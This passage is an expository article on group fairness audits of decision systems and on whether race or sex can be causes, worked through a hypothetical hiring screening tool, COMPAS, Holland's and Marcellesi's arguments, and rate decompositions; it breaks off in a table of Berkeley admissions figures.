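# Group fairness audits and immutable attributes: descriptive and causal interpretations

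## What a group fairness audit measures and what a causal claim would add

A group fairness audit compares how a decision process treats people who differ in race, sex, religion or another protected attribute, meaning a characteristic that law or ethics forbids as a basis for certain decisions. Auditors examine hiring software, credit scores, bail decisions and public services. They count how many people in each group got the job or the loan, and how often the process was wrong about each group. The differences they find are called disparities, whatever their cause. Whether an audit can support the further conclusion that race or sex caused a disparity is disputed, because race and sex are immutable attributes in the sense that no experimenter can assign them to a person as a treatment.

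### A worked example: the screening tool

Suppose an employer uses software to decide which job applicants to interview. Groups A and B each send 1,000 applications, and the employer records whether each applicant has relevant experience.

| Group | Relevant experience | Applicants | Selection rate | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 600 | 70% | 420 |
| A | No | 400 | 20% | 80 |
| A | All | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
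| B | Yes | 300 | 60% | 180 |
| B | No | 700 | 15% | 105 |
| B | All | 1,000 | 28.5% | 285 |

The tool selects 420 + 80 = 500 of A's applicants, or 50%, and 180 + 105 = 285 of B's, or 28.5%. The gap is 21.5 percentage points, and the ratio is 28.5 / 50 = 0.57, well under the four-fifths benchmark in US employment guidelines. Fewer of B's applicants have experience, and the tool also selects B's applicants at a lower rate than A's whether or not they have it. Estimating how much each of these contributes to the gap requires a separate calculation with its own assumptions.

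Real audits have the same form but usually less information. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those who got jobs, a difference that was not statistically significant. For jobs paying between €15,000 and €24,000, however, the agency shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, a ratio of 0.786. The records did not include candidates' qualifications or experience, so the audit could not make the simple split in the table above. The paper therefore presents the disparities as differences in outcome, not as effects of any one part of the system. But it also rules out candidates' preferences as the source of a gap in full-time jobs, because agency staff do the matching. Ruling out a cause is itself a causal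 claim, and this one depends on knowledge of how the agency works, which selection rates don't provide.

### The metrics

A group fairness metric is a number that compares groups on selection rates, error rates or the accuracy of scores. Write G for the group, D for the decision (1 if the tool selects the applicant), S for any score behind the decision, and Y for the outcome the decision tries to anticipate, here whether the applicant would do the job well (1 if so). The simplest metrics compare selection rates:

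Difference: P(D = 1 | G = A) − P(D = 1 | G = B)

Ratio: P(D = 1 | G = B) / P(D = 1 | G = A)

A difference of zero is known as demographic parity. Other metrics bring in the outcome. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a condition called equalized odds, under which both of the following rates are the same in every group:

True positive rate: P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G)

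False positive rate: P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G)

Their weaker condition, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates, so good applicants have the same chance of selection in A as in B. Calibration conditions on the score instead of the outcome. It holds when P(Y = 1 | S = s, G) is the same in every group at each score s, so that a score of 7 goes with the same chance of success in every group.

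Only the selection-rate metrics can be computed for the screening tool. The others require the outcome Y, and the employer never learns how rejected applicants would have performed.

The best-known case with outcome data is COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending that courts in Broward County, Florida, have used in bail decisions. Stanford's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course chapter, recomputes the metrics for 5,278 defendants, counting a score of 5 or more out of 10 as high risk. Among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, 42.3% of Black defendants and 22.0% of White defendants had been labelled high risk. Among those labelled high risk, 65.0% of Black defendants and 59.5% of White defendants were arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica based its charge of bias on the first comparison, while the developer, Northpointe, defended the score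 with figures like the second. Both sides' calculations were correct. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) sets out the relevant theorem, which states that when the outcome is more common in one group than another, no predictor can satisfy both equalized odds and calibration, except in highly restrictive cases. In the COMPAS data, 52.3% of Black defendants and 39.1% of White defendants were arrested again.

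A metric can also look good or bad for reasons unrelated to fair treatment. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) describe a bank that scores loan applicants by neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If people of different races default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still use them to reject creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-default areas. Conversely, when risk is distributed differently in two groups, even a perfectly accurate score with a single cut-off will generally produce unequal error rates, so unequal error rates do not prove a double standard.

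All these metrics are computed from the observed joint distribution of group, prediction and outcome. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" and construct two hypothetical settings to show their limits. In one, the most accurate score combines a record of past conduct with group membership, or with a stand-in for it such as the language a person speaks at home. In the other, the most accurate score is income, which predicts repayment directly and differs between the groups. The first score looks like profiling, while the second is not obviously so. With suitable numbers, group, outcome and score have the same joint distribution in both settings, so every oblivious metric takes the same value in both.

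*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) turned the example into a theorem that no "observational criterion" can determine in general whether the protected attribute influences the most accurate predictor through a path that people would not accept as legitimate. The proof depends on finely balanced parameters, and under some known conditions the two structures can be distinguished from data. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that such balances arise naturally when someone designs a predictor.

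The screening tool example needs no fine balance, because its table omits some information about applicants. The same table could come from a tool that takes group membership as an input and marks B's applicants down for it, or from one that never receives the group field. The second tool might select 80% of applicants with recent experience and 50% of those with old experience. Among applicants without experience, it might select 35% of those with a training certificate and 10% of the rest. If 400 of A's 600 experienced applicants and 100 of B's 300 have recent experience, the tool selects 420 from A and 180 from B. If 160 of A's 400 inexperienced applicants and 140 of B's 700 hold the certificate, it selects 80 from A and 105 from B. These numbers match every cell of the table.

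### The vocabulary of causes

A descriptive claim is about how outcomes are distributed across groups in a given population, such as "the tool selected 50% of A's applicants and 28.5% of B's." A causal claim is that an outcome would have differed if something else had been different. Most of the literature expresses causal claims in one of two formal languages, and it is fairly easy to translate between them.

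A potential outcome is the outcome a unit would have under a given treatment, whether or not it received that treatment. Each applicant to the screening tool would have two potential outcomes, D(A) and D(B), which are the decisions they would get as a member of group A and as a member of group B. The effect of group on that applicant is the difference between the two. The employer's records contain only D(B) for applicants from B.

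A structural causal model starts from the process that generates the data. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, give the standard definition: a set of background variables, a set of observed variables, a function that fixes each observed variable from the others and the background, and a probability distribution over the background. A model of the screening tool could have three lines, where U and V are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, E is experience, and the arrow means "takes its value from":

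G ← A or B, with equal probability

E ← yes if U is below 0.6 (group A) or below 0.3 (group B)

D ← selected if V is below the table's selection rate for that G and E

An intervention replaces one of these lines with a constant and leaves the others unchanged. For instance, setting G to A for all 2,000 applicants gives a selection rate of 50% in this model. Leaving the other lines unchanged is legitimate only under modularity, the assumption that one variable can change without changing the mechanisms that set the rest. Counterfactual fairness is a fairness criterion that uses this kind of intervention on race or sex.

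The three-line model reproduces the table, but so would many others, and the differences between them matter. A confounder affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. If A and B are religious groups, for example, the region where applicants grew up may affect both their religion and their chance of finding relevant work. Religion and selection would then vary together even if neither affected the other. A mediator is a variable through which a cause affects an outcome. Experience is a mediator for the screening tool if belonging to B makes experience harder to get.

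The total effect of group on selection is the change in the selection rate when an intervention moves everyone from B to A and their experience changes accordingly. In the three-line model, this effect is the full 21.5 points, but only because the model contains no confounder.

The direct effect is the part of the effect that does not pass through the listed mediators. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, distinguishes two versions. The controlled version fixes the mediator at one level for everybody. In the three-line model, moving from B to A raises the chance of selection by 10 points if everyone has experience and by 5 points if nobody does. The natural version lets each person keep the mediator level they would have had anyway. For sex and hiring, it measures how men's hiring would change if employers treated men's applications as though they were women's.

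The indirect effect is the part that passes through the mediators. For the screening tool, it is the change in selection that would result if the tool still treated applicants as members of B, but their experience were what it would have been in A.

Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate the distinction with admissions figures from the University of California, Berkeley, where men were 14 percentage points more likely to be admitted than women. In their model, being male adds α directly to the chance of admission and λ to the chance of applying to a science department, and applying to science adds β to the chance of admission. The gap in admission rates then equals α + λβ. The data fit α = 0, λ = 0.2 and β = 0.7, which describes a university that ignores sex and admits science applicants at a higher rate. A 14-point gap on its own would fit α = 0.14 and λ = 0 equally well, which describes a university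 that directly favours men. Figures for each department can distinguish the two cases, provided that no unrecorded factor affects both the choice of department and the admission decision.

### Three doubts about the causal question

An experienced applicant from B whom the screening tool rejected might ask whether it would have selected her had she been a member of A. The 70% rate for A's experienced applicants does not answer this, because those applicants may differ from her in ways the table omits. It is also unclear what else would be different about her if she were a member of A. She might have the same experience, or the experience she would have acquired had she lived as a member of A, and perhaps a different name, school and address as well. Some philosophers and statisticians hold that this supposition has no definite meaning, while others treat it as an ordinary exercise in causal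 modelling.

Objections to causal claims about race or gender often combine three doubts that are better kept separate: whether the effect has a meaning, whether anyone can estimate it, and whether it is the effect that matters morally. Kilbertus and colleagues, for example, write in a single sentence that interventions on race or gender are hard to conceptualise and that nobody can perform them in a randomised trial. These are different problems, because an effect can be well defined even if nobody can intervene on its cause. In its account of the dispute, *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) cites Pearl's example of the moon, which nobody can move but whose gravitational effect on the tides is well defined.

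The most radical doubt is about what causal claims about immutable attributes mean. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) compares supposing that Suzy had not thrown a rock at a window with supposing that Nora, whom a university rejected, had not been Latina. To evaluate either counterfactual, one decides which facts to hold fixed, changes the supposed fact and traces what follows. The choice of fixed facts causes little trouble in Suzy's case, but it determines the result in Nora's, where different choices can lead to contradictory conclusions.

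A causal diagram may include an arrow from sex to choice of department. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) argues that this relation is constitutive, meaning that such social patterns are part of what it is to have a sex in our society rather than effects of it. If so, an analyst who deletes the arrow and keeps the variable "sex" is no longer analyzing sex as it exists in our society. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, defends a well-defined effect by asking about the decision-maker instead of the applicant. The decision-maker could respond to one person or to another of a different race, and we can compare the two responses even if the two people also differ in other traits.

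Someone who accepts that the effect has a meaning may still doubt that anyone can estimate it. This doubt is about evidence, but more evidence of the same kind often does not resolve it. Plečko and Bareinboim cite a theorem that observational data alone almost never suffice to recover the distribution of counterfactual outcomes, so an analyst has to add assumptions about the causal structure. Ten million applications to the screening tool would give very precise selection rates but no information about recent experience or training certificates if the employer never recorded them. Given this kind of uncertainty, *Causal Humility* (2026) proposes that the authority people grant to a causal fairness claim should be proportional to the evidence for the causal account behind it. This rule is sensible, but it does not address the doubt about meaning, because evidence for a model cannot define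 an undefined quantity.

The remaining doubt is moral, because a study may define an effect clearly and estimate it well but still have chosen the wrong effect. Pearl holds that discrimination suits over hiring concern the direct effect of sex or race, not the effect of sex on qualifications or of qualifications on hiring. The direct effect is relevant to a complaint that an employer marks down applicants from group B. But a complaint that the employer demands experience the job hardly requires, knowing that applicants from group B seldom have it, would stand even if the direct effect were zero.

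Splitting the effect more finely still requires a moral judgment about which causal paths are fair. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) gives a hiring example in which sex affects the decision directly and also through education and hobbies. It treats the path through education as fair and the path through hobbies as unfair, but nothing in the equations justifies this classification. Kilbertus and colleagues make the judgment explicit by defining a "resolving" variable as one that the protected attribute influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory.

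Whether an analysis holds other traits equal can change its finding. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on whether Hispanic voters favour a Hispanic candidate and found no detectable preference when the candidates' other traits were held equal, but did find one when those traits were allowed to vary with ethnicity.

If the screening tool's input includes a group field, an engineer can take a stored application from B, change that one field to A, and run the software again. The meaning of the change is clear, and the engineer can read both outputs directly. Only the moral doubt remains, because the second run cannot show whether the result bears on the grievance of B's applicants, whose applications differ from A's in much more than one field.

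## The argument that attributes a person cannot change have no causal effect

An engineer can change the group recorded in a stored application, but nobody can change the applicant's group in a comparable way. The statistician Paul Holland concluded from this that a person's race has no causal effect on a hiring decision or on anything else. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, made the argument for attributes in general. Holland (2003), in *Causation and Race*, used it to criticize researchers who interpret the coefficient on race in a regression as an effect.

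### Holland's case

For Holland, a cause is something that an experimenter could in principle give to some units and withhold from others, even if practical or ethical obstacles prevent the experiment. No one would deny schooling to a random half of a city's children, but schooling can still be a cause of test scores, because any given child could have had it or gone without. On this account, a child's race or sex cannot be a cause, because an experimenter could not assign it. Holland and Donald Rubin, whose model the 1986 paper sets out, made up the motto "no causation without manipulation" for this rule.

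The rule comes from the definition of an effect as the difference between a unit's two potential outcomes. Write Yt and Yc for the outcomes under a treatment t and an alternative c, and let S record which of the two a unit received. Researchers want the average effect, but the data supply only a comparison between different units:

Average effect: E(Yt − Yc)

Observed difference: E(Y | S = t) − E(Y | S = c)

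In a randomised experiment, the observed difference between groups estimates the average effect. In other studies, a researcher needs further assumptions to infer the effect from the difference. Holland argues that an attribute has no effect to infer. An effect would require an applicant from B to have a second outcome, the one the same person would have as a member of A. Holland holds that this is impossible because a unit whose attribute changed would no longer be the same unit.

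A linear regression of selection on group and experience for the 2,000 applicants to the screening tool gives a coefficient on group of about 7.2 percentage points. This is a weighted average of the 10-point gap among experienced applicants and the 5-point gap among the rest. An economist might report that belonging to B lowers the chance of selection by 7.2 points. On Holland's view, the figure is only a comparison of two sets of people. He holds that group membership has no effect to estimate, so a larger sample or more controls would not make the figure an estimate of one.

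Holland illustrates the difference with a student who did well on an exam. If we say she did well because her teacher coached her, we are comparing her score with the one she would have got without coaching. There is no second score for her to compare when we say she did well because she is a woman, and Holland takes this claim to mean only that women did better than men in some sense.

### The role left for race

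In Holland's 2003 report, researchers can still use race to ask whether a real treatment has different effects in different groups, which statisticians call an interaction. Holland's example is a study of tests designed to alter the distribution of scores among Black and White test takers, where the test is the treatment. Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt (2017), in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, give a similar example from British drinking guidelines. An expert committee reviewed the effects of alcohol on men and women separately, then recommended the same limits for both. The committee had to consider what happens when a woman drinks more or less, but not what would happen if she were a man.

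Suppose a placement scheme gives work experience to randomly chosen applicants, and the screening tool then selects people at the rates in its table. Experience raises the chance of selection from 20% to 70% in A, a gain of 50 percentage points, and from 15% to 60% in B, a gain of 45. The interaction is the 5-point difference between these gains. It is also the difference between the group gap among experienced applicants (10 points) and the gap among inexperienced ones (5 points). For Holland, only the first description is causal, because a scheme can give applicants experience but not membership of A.

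Interactions of this kind can miss plain discrimination. If the tool selected 60% of B's experienced applicants and 10% of its inexperienced ones, experience would raise the selection rate by 50 percentage points in both groups. The interaction would be zero, even though B's rate would be 10 points lower than A's at each level of experience. Holland's side can answer this objection by making the tool the treatment. If the employer replaced it with one that selected 70% of experienced and 20% of inexperienced applicants in both groups, B's applicants in the original table would get 210 + 140 = 350 interviews instead of 285. B's rate would rise by 6.5 points, and A's would stay at 50%. An auditor can therefore say that replacing the tool affects the groups differently without supposing that anybody belonged to a different group, and this provides much of what people want from a causal claim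 about race.

### Almost everything comes after race

Even if Holland's argument is wrong and race does have effects, they are hard to estimate because people have their race before almost anything else a researcher could record about them. *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (Wasow and Sen, 2025) lists this as a separate problem from the impossibility of manipulating race.

Holland's model separates variables that take their values before exposure to the cause from those that take them afterwards. A researcher can safely hold only the earlier ones constant when comparing people. In a drug trial, a researcher can compare patients who had the same blood pressure on the first day, but comparing patients with the same blood pressure a month later may hide the drug's effect. If a person has their race from conception, then schooling, health, address and work experience all come after exposure, like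 the later blood pressure reading. Comparing applicants with the same experience shrinks the screening tool's gap from 21.5 points to 10 or 5, but if membership of B makes experience harder to get, that comparison leaves out part of the effect.

The comparison can also distort the part that remains. Daniel and colleagues discuss a puzzle about low-birthweight babies, in which the babies of mothers who smoked can seem to do better than the rest. If a small baby's mother did not smoke, something else made the baby small, possibly a birth defect far more dangerous than smoking. The same could happen with experience. If B's members have to overcome more to get it, the 300 who have it may be abler or more persistent than A's 600. If the tool also scored those qualities, the 10-point gap would understate how far it marks B's applicants down.

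Some variables, such as a parent's income before the child's conception, come before the child's race, and a researcher could treat them as background. But if discrimination had already lowered that income, holding it fixed would exclude the inherited disadvantage from the effect of race. The choice of background variables also depends on when the supposed cause acts. If the cause is what a recruiter perceives on opening an application, as James Greiner and Donald Rubin propose, the applicant's experience comes first, so a researcher could treat it as background too.

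### Marcellesi's five premises

Marcellesi (2013), in *Is race a cause?*, reconstructs the argument against race as a cause in five premises:

1. Race is a necessary property of a person.
2. So a person of one race could not have been of another.
3. So no claim of the form "had this person been of another race, then..." can be true, except trivially.
4. So the effect of race on an individual is undefined.
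5. Anything that is a cause has a defined effect on individuals.

It follows that race is not a cause.

Premise 2 only spells out what "necessary" means. Premise 3 relies on a common convention in the logic of counterfactuals that any conditional with an impossible antecedent is true. "Had she been a member of A, the tool would have selected her" and "had she been a member of A, the tool would have rejected her" would then both be true, which leaves her without a usable potential outcome. Some logicians reject the convention, but Marcellesi does not contest this step.

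Holland reaches premise 4 in fewer steps. Each unit has only one value of an attribute, a or b, so the outcomes under a and under b cannot both exist for that unit. But each unit in an experiment also receives only one treatment, so this reasoning alone would rule out treatment effects in experiments too. Holland separates the two cases by saying that the treatment could have been different and the attribute could not, so his argument depends entirely on premise 1.

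Marcellesi argues against premise 5 with one of Holland's own examples. Holland denies that achievement in primary school can cause a pupil's choice of secondary school, because it is hard to conceive of achievement as a treatment. But a pupil's results help determine which schools will admit her, so achievement looks like a cause even though it has no defined individual effect. Marcellesi adds that some methods of causal inference, such as Charles Ragin's qualitative comparative analysis, do not define effects by counterfactuals.

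Holland can fairly answer that premise 5 concerns one sense of "cause", and the 1986 paper openly acknowledges that there are others. *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation* likewise describes the counterfactual theory as strictly a theory of actions, but treats the refusal to call anything else a cause as a naïve extreme. Earthquakes cause destruction though nobody can prevent them, and a researcher can still look for actions that would reduce the harm. The school example may also show only that Holland applied the rule too strictly, since an experimenter could alter the marks that a secondary school receives. But if "cause" means "possible treatment", the conclusion that race is not a cause does little to settle whether it is one in the sense most people have in mind.

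Premise 1 is harder to defend. Its support comes from Holland's rule that a variable is causal if it could be a treatment in some experiment, even an impractical one. As worded, the rule doesn't cover variables that fail this condition, so Marcellesi charitably reads the condition as necessary as well as sufficient. Even then, the counterfactual definition requires only that the unit could have been in another state, not that an experiment could have put it there. For example, the moon could have had a different orbit even if no conceivable experimenter could move it. Marcellesi replaces the motto with "No causation without counterfactual states". The argument defeats the rule as a test of what is possible, but it leaves open whether a person could have been of another race.

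Marcellesi then argues that race passes Holland's test anyway. The argument treats a person's race as a function of biological and environmental factors, including social and cultural ones. In an imagined experiment, an experimenter randomly assigns both kinds of factors to embryos thirty days after conception, using genetic engineering to set the biological factors and swapping embryos between mothers to set the environmental ones. The experiment would be morally objectionable and is far beyond current technology, but it seems consistent with logic and the laws of nature. Because the embryo exists before the assignment, Marcellesi can also say that the same unit could have received either race. A defender of Holland might reply that such extensive engineering replaces the embryo instead of altering it.

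The experiment works only under some theories of race. Marcellesi concedes in a footnote that if races are groups united by descent, the procedure does not assign race at all, because a swapped and re-engineered embryo still has its original ancestors. Holland's premise 1 then looks much more plausible, since it is hard to see how a person could have had entirely different ancestors and still been that person. Marcellesi mainly replies by asking why economists or epidemiologists should use such a concept. Another reply is that descent fixes someone's race only together with a social rule for classifying people by descent, and a society with a different rule could put the same person, with the same ancestors, in a different race. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* traces the whole debate back to the question of what race is, which seems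 right on this point.

### The society with a 30% wage gap

Marcellesi's positive argument starts from an imaginary society with two racial groups and a single employer. The workers have the same degrees, experience, skills and preferences, and they work equally hard. The employer believes that one group's work is worth 30% less, so he pays every member of that group 30% less than members of the other in equivalent jobs. The obvious explanation for a low-paid worker's wage is her race together with the employer's belief. It also seems true that she would have earned more if she had belonged to the other group. Anyone who denies that race is a cause has to give up this explanation.

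The main alternative treats the employer's perception of her race, rather than her race itself, as the cause. Marcellesi objects that the same reasoning would replace work experience with perceived experience, and that with many employers it becomes unclear whose perception matters. A further objection is that something must cause the perception. If it is her skin colour, which only correlates with race, the employer seems to be discriminating by colour and will underpay some people outside the group but not everyone within it. The first objection is weak, because employers do act on perceived experience. The last is stronger, although it assumes that race is separate from the features by which people recognise it.

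Holland's side can also explain the gap without mentioning perception. The employer's pay rule is a possible treatment. Abolishing it would raise the low-paid group's wages by about 43%, from 70 to 100, and leave the others' wages unchanged, so the rule causes the gap and race identifies the workers it affects. Marcellesi could ask why the rule lowers this worker's wage and not her colleague's. The natural answer is "because of her race", and Holland would have to read that "because" as something other than a cause. Both accounts lead to the same remedy in an audit of the employer, but Marcellesi's is closer to what people ordinarily mean by racial discrimination.

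Clark Glymour and Madelyn Glymour argued in a 2014 commentary, *Race and Sex Are Causes*, that both attributes can be causes. The commentary was part of a dispute with epidemiologists who preferred to study racial inequality without defining an intervention on race. Daniel and colleagues, who side with the epidemiologists, call the dispute a storm in a teacup because the parties were discussing different kinds of statement. They say it would be very strange to exclude race and sex as possible values of E in the statement "Exposure E is a cause of disease D." But in "E raises the risk of D by 20%," the number has no meaning until the writer specifies the comparison. Daniel and colleagues therefore accept the Glymours' thesis, but their distinction implies that the thesis alone cannot justify any estimate.

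### Sex, age, religion and disability

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) says causal discrimination is hard to define precisely for attributes such as race and gender, and *Causal Diagrams* notes similar arguments about age. Discrimination law also covers religion and disability, and Holland's argument does not apply equally to all these attributes.

The objection from descent applies to race but not to sex, because brothers and sisters have the same ancestors. Daniel and colleagues argue that one can sensibly suppose that a woman had not inherited a mutation in the gene BRCA1, with her other genes and her surroundings at conception unchanged. One could similarly suppose that the sperm had carried a Y chromosome instead of an X. That change would be definite, but it would precede nearly everything measurable about the person, including how parents and teachers treated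 her.

Everyone's age changes, but an experimenter cannot change a person's age without changing something else. Age is the current date minus the date of birth, so a 60-year-old applicant could be 30 only if she had applied 30 years earlier or been born 30 years later. Applying earlier would have put her in a different labour market, while being born later would have given her different schooling.

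Religion looks more like a treatment because people can convert to a religion or leave it. However, it fits Holland's remarks on voluntary acts better than it fits the clear categories of attribute and treatment. Holland doubts that an experimenter can expose a student to studying, because preventing her from studying differs from her choosing not to. Forced conversion differs from chosen conversion in the same way. Being raised in a faith differs from both, and comes before most of what an employer records.

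Whether a disability can be treated as a cause depends on its origin. An injury at age 40 could in principle be a treatment, although the experiment would be unethical, so Holland's argument does not apply to it. The person's education and earlier career precede the injury and are legitimate background variables. A disability present from birth raises the same timing problem as race, because it precedes education and career, though it need not depend on descent.

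### Which change?

These objections defeat the general claim that race cannot be a cause because nobody can manipulate it. Judea Pearl's school rejects the claim outright, and *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* says the motto "no causation without manipulation" has become a dogma in some research communities. But Holland's opponents also have reason to accept a narrower demand, that anyone who reports an effect of race should say what change they have in mind. Woodward (2026), in *Race as a Cause*, similarly treats difficulty in manipulating a property as a frequent sign that causal claims about it need disambiguation.

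Suppose a study concludes that a group of white people would have had a 20% lower risk of some disease had they been Afro-Caribbean. Daniel and colleagues point out that this conclusion leaves open whether the change happens at conception, whether it replaces the people's genes, and whether they grow up in their own families or in similar Afro-Caribbean ones. It also leaves open what would make those families similar.

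The answers determine which data are relevant. Daniel and colleagues' test is whether imposing the hypothetical condition on people who already meet its description would leave their outcomes unchanged. Suppose the change gives white participants new genes but leaves them in white families. If the study's Afro-Caribbean participants grew up in Afro-Caribbean families, imposing the same condition on them would also change their upbringing, so their observed health cannot be used to infer what white participants' health would be after the change.

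The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) gives a further reason to specify the change. It describes passing as a member of another race as a real manipulation of race, though the evidence on passing is almost all anecdotal. It also points out that if everyone could switch race at will, members of a disadvantaged group would join the privileged one, and a deep racial hierarchy could not exist. An analyst who supposes that one applicant's race is different therefore has to hold the rest of society fixed, and the answer does not apply to a society where anyone may switch.

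For the screening tool, the size of the effect depends on which change is considered. Assuming no confounder affects the comparison, the selection rate of B's applicants would be 21.5 points higher if they had lived their whole lives as members of A. If they kept their present experience and the tool applied A's rates to them, their selection rate would rise by 6.5 points. The regression coefficient of 7.2 differs from both because it weights experienced and inexperienced applicants in proportions that neither group has.

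## The descriptive reading of an audit and what it assumes

On the descriptive reading, the screening tool's selection rates are a complete finding, and the auditor makes no claim about what would happen if anyone's group membership changed. The auditor therefore doesn't have to say what it would mean for an applicant from B to have belonged to A. Some health researchers define disparities this way. *Estimating racial health disparities among adverse birth outcomes* examined 34 outcomes across about 15 million US births and counted any raised risk in a racial or ethnic group as a disparity, whether or not it seemed unjust. The paper's reason is that researchers have to model the causes of a disease fairly well before anyone can debate whether those causes are just.

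### The case for description

Selection rates mean the same thing under any theory of what race is. Holland and Marcellesi disagree about whether race can be a cause, but both would count 285 selections among B's 1,000 applications. The count depends only on the group recorded on each form, so it doesn't require a theory of how an applicant could have belonged to a different group.

A second auditor with the employer's log can also repeat the count and correct any mistake in it, but no log contains the decisions that B's applicants would have received as members of A. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) relies on a similar advantage, since its group comparisons require less knowledge than counterfactual fairness does, although it allows only groups that meet a weak causal condition.

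The uncertainty in a raw gap is ordinary sampling uncertainty. If the 2,000 applications are a random sample from a longer stream that the same tool handles, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000 + 0.285 × 0.715 / 1,000) = 0.021, or 2.1 points,

and the 95% interval runs from about 17 to 26 points. With 100 applicants in each group it would run from 8 to 35. If the audit concerns only these 2,000 people, there is no sampling error at all. The interval allows for chance in who happened to apply, but not for errors in the records.

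A figure of this kind is enough to detect a pattern and justify an inquiry. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, compares fairness metrics to fingerprints on a murder weapon, which count against a suspect even though a murderer can wear gloves and an innocent person can own a weapon that someone else stole. An unequal metric is likewise a reason to suspect unfairness, though later findings may cancel that reason. Its strength depends on what investigators would expect of a fair system in that setting. If borrowers use a credit score to judge their own ability to repay, Fleisher would expect the score to mean the same thing for every group. When repayment rates differ between groups, such a score will have unequal false positive rates, so unequal rates are not evidence of unfairness in that case.

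Descriptive figures also let people follow a gap over time. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Health Care Experiences for Veterans* first plots each group's unadjusted patient ratings of care from 2016 to 2021, then turns to statistical models.

### Splitting the 21.5 points

Part of the screening tool's gap goes with the groups' different experience. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, published a way to divide the difference between two groups' rates into a part that comes from the groups' composition and a part that comes from different rates within each category. Demographers use it to ask how much of the difference between two populations' death rates goes with their ages. For the screening tool, the categories are the two levels of experience. With A's selection rates in the first line and B's mix of experience in the second, the decomposition is:

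From different experience: (0.6 − 0.3) × 70 + (0.4 − 0.7) × 20 = 21 − 6 = 15 points

Within experience levels: 0.3 × (70 − 60) + 0.7 × (20 − 15) = 3 + 3.5 = 6.5 points

If B's mix of experience stays fixed, the 95% interval for the second part is about 3 to 10 points.

Other weights give other splits. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) explains that Kitagawa's own two-part formula uses the averages of the two groups' rates and mixes as weights. Here that gives 14.25 points for composition and 7.25 for rates. Weighting the difference in mix by B's rates and the difference in rates by A's mix gives 13.5 and 8. Kitagawa also had a three-part version, which here gives 13.5 points for composition, 6.5 for rates and 1.5 for the interaction between them. The interaction arises because A has a larger share of experienced applicants, among whom the difference in rates is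 larger.

Every version adds up to 21.5, so the total is no basis for choosing among them. B's mix suits an audit about the applicants B actually sent. An auditor should choose the weights before seeing the results, because otherwise an employer could pick the version with the smallest within-level gap.

The method uses only shares and rates, which an employer can publish without releasing anyone's application. Economists can get the same figures from regressions. In 1973 Alan Blinder and Ronald Oaxaca independently published methods for splitting a wage gap into a part that comes from differences in workers' characteristics and a part that comes from differences in the returns on those characteristics. Oaxaca interpreted the second part of the gap between men and women as an estimate of discrimination. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that the regression method and Kitagawa's give the same results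 when the outcome is yes or no, the characteristics are categories and the regression is linear. These conditions would hold for the screening tool.

Economists often label the two parts "explained" and "unexplained". On the descriptive reading, "explained" is an arithmetic label, and the unexplained 6.5 points are not an estimate of discrimination. An analyst would need the further assumptions of a causal model to interpret them as a direct effect of group membership.

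### A third field

Suppose the employer's records also show whether each applicant has an unbroken work record, meaning no gaps between jobs. At each level of experience, 75% of A's applicants and 50% of B's have an unbroken record.

| Relevant experience | Unbroken record | A's applicants | B's applicants | Selection rate in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 450 | 150 | 80% |
| Yes | No | 150 | 150 | 40% |
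| No | Yes | 300 | 350 | 25% |
| No | No | 100 | 350 | 5% |

These rates reproduce the original table. Among experienced applicants, for example, A's rate is 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 = 70% and B's is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60%. (For B's inexperienced applicants, the nearest whole numbers are 88 and 17 selections.) But applicants who match on both fields now have the same selection rate in either group. The 6.5 points within experience levels have turned into a difference in work records:

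0.3 × 0.25 × 40 + 0.7 × 0.25 × 20 = 3 + 3.5 = 6.5 points

The earlier gaps of 10 points among experienced applicants and 21.5 points among all applicants are still correct. They still support the statement that, among applicants with the same experience, the tool selected B's at a lower rate, but they no longer support the claim that the tool penalises B's applicants for their group.

The third field does not clear the employer either. People take breaks from work to have children, care for relatives or recover from illness. If B's applicants do so more often, they may object to a tool that counts the breaks against them.

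### Berkeley in 1973

Graduate admissions at Berkeley raise the same problems with real data. In autumn 1973, the university admitted 44.2% of 8,442 male applicants and 34.6% of 4,321 female applicants (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*). When Peter Bickel and colleagues compared admission rates department by department in 1975, they found no significant difference between men and women. Women had tended to apply to departments that were hard to get into, so the researchers attributed the overall gap to wider social biases and found no pattern of discrimination by the admissions committees.

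The familiar 14-point gap comes from the six largest departments only. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, a teaching page based on a statistics textbook, gives their figures:

| Department | Women admitted | Men admitted | Women applying | Men applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 62% | 108 | 825 |
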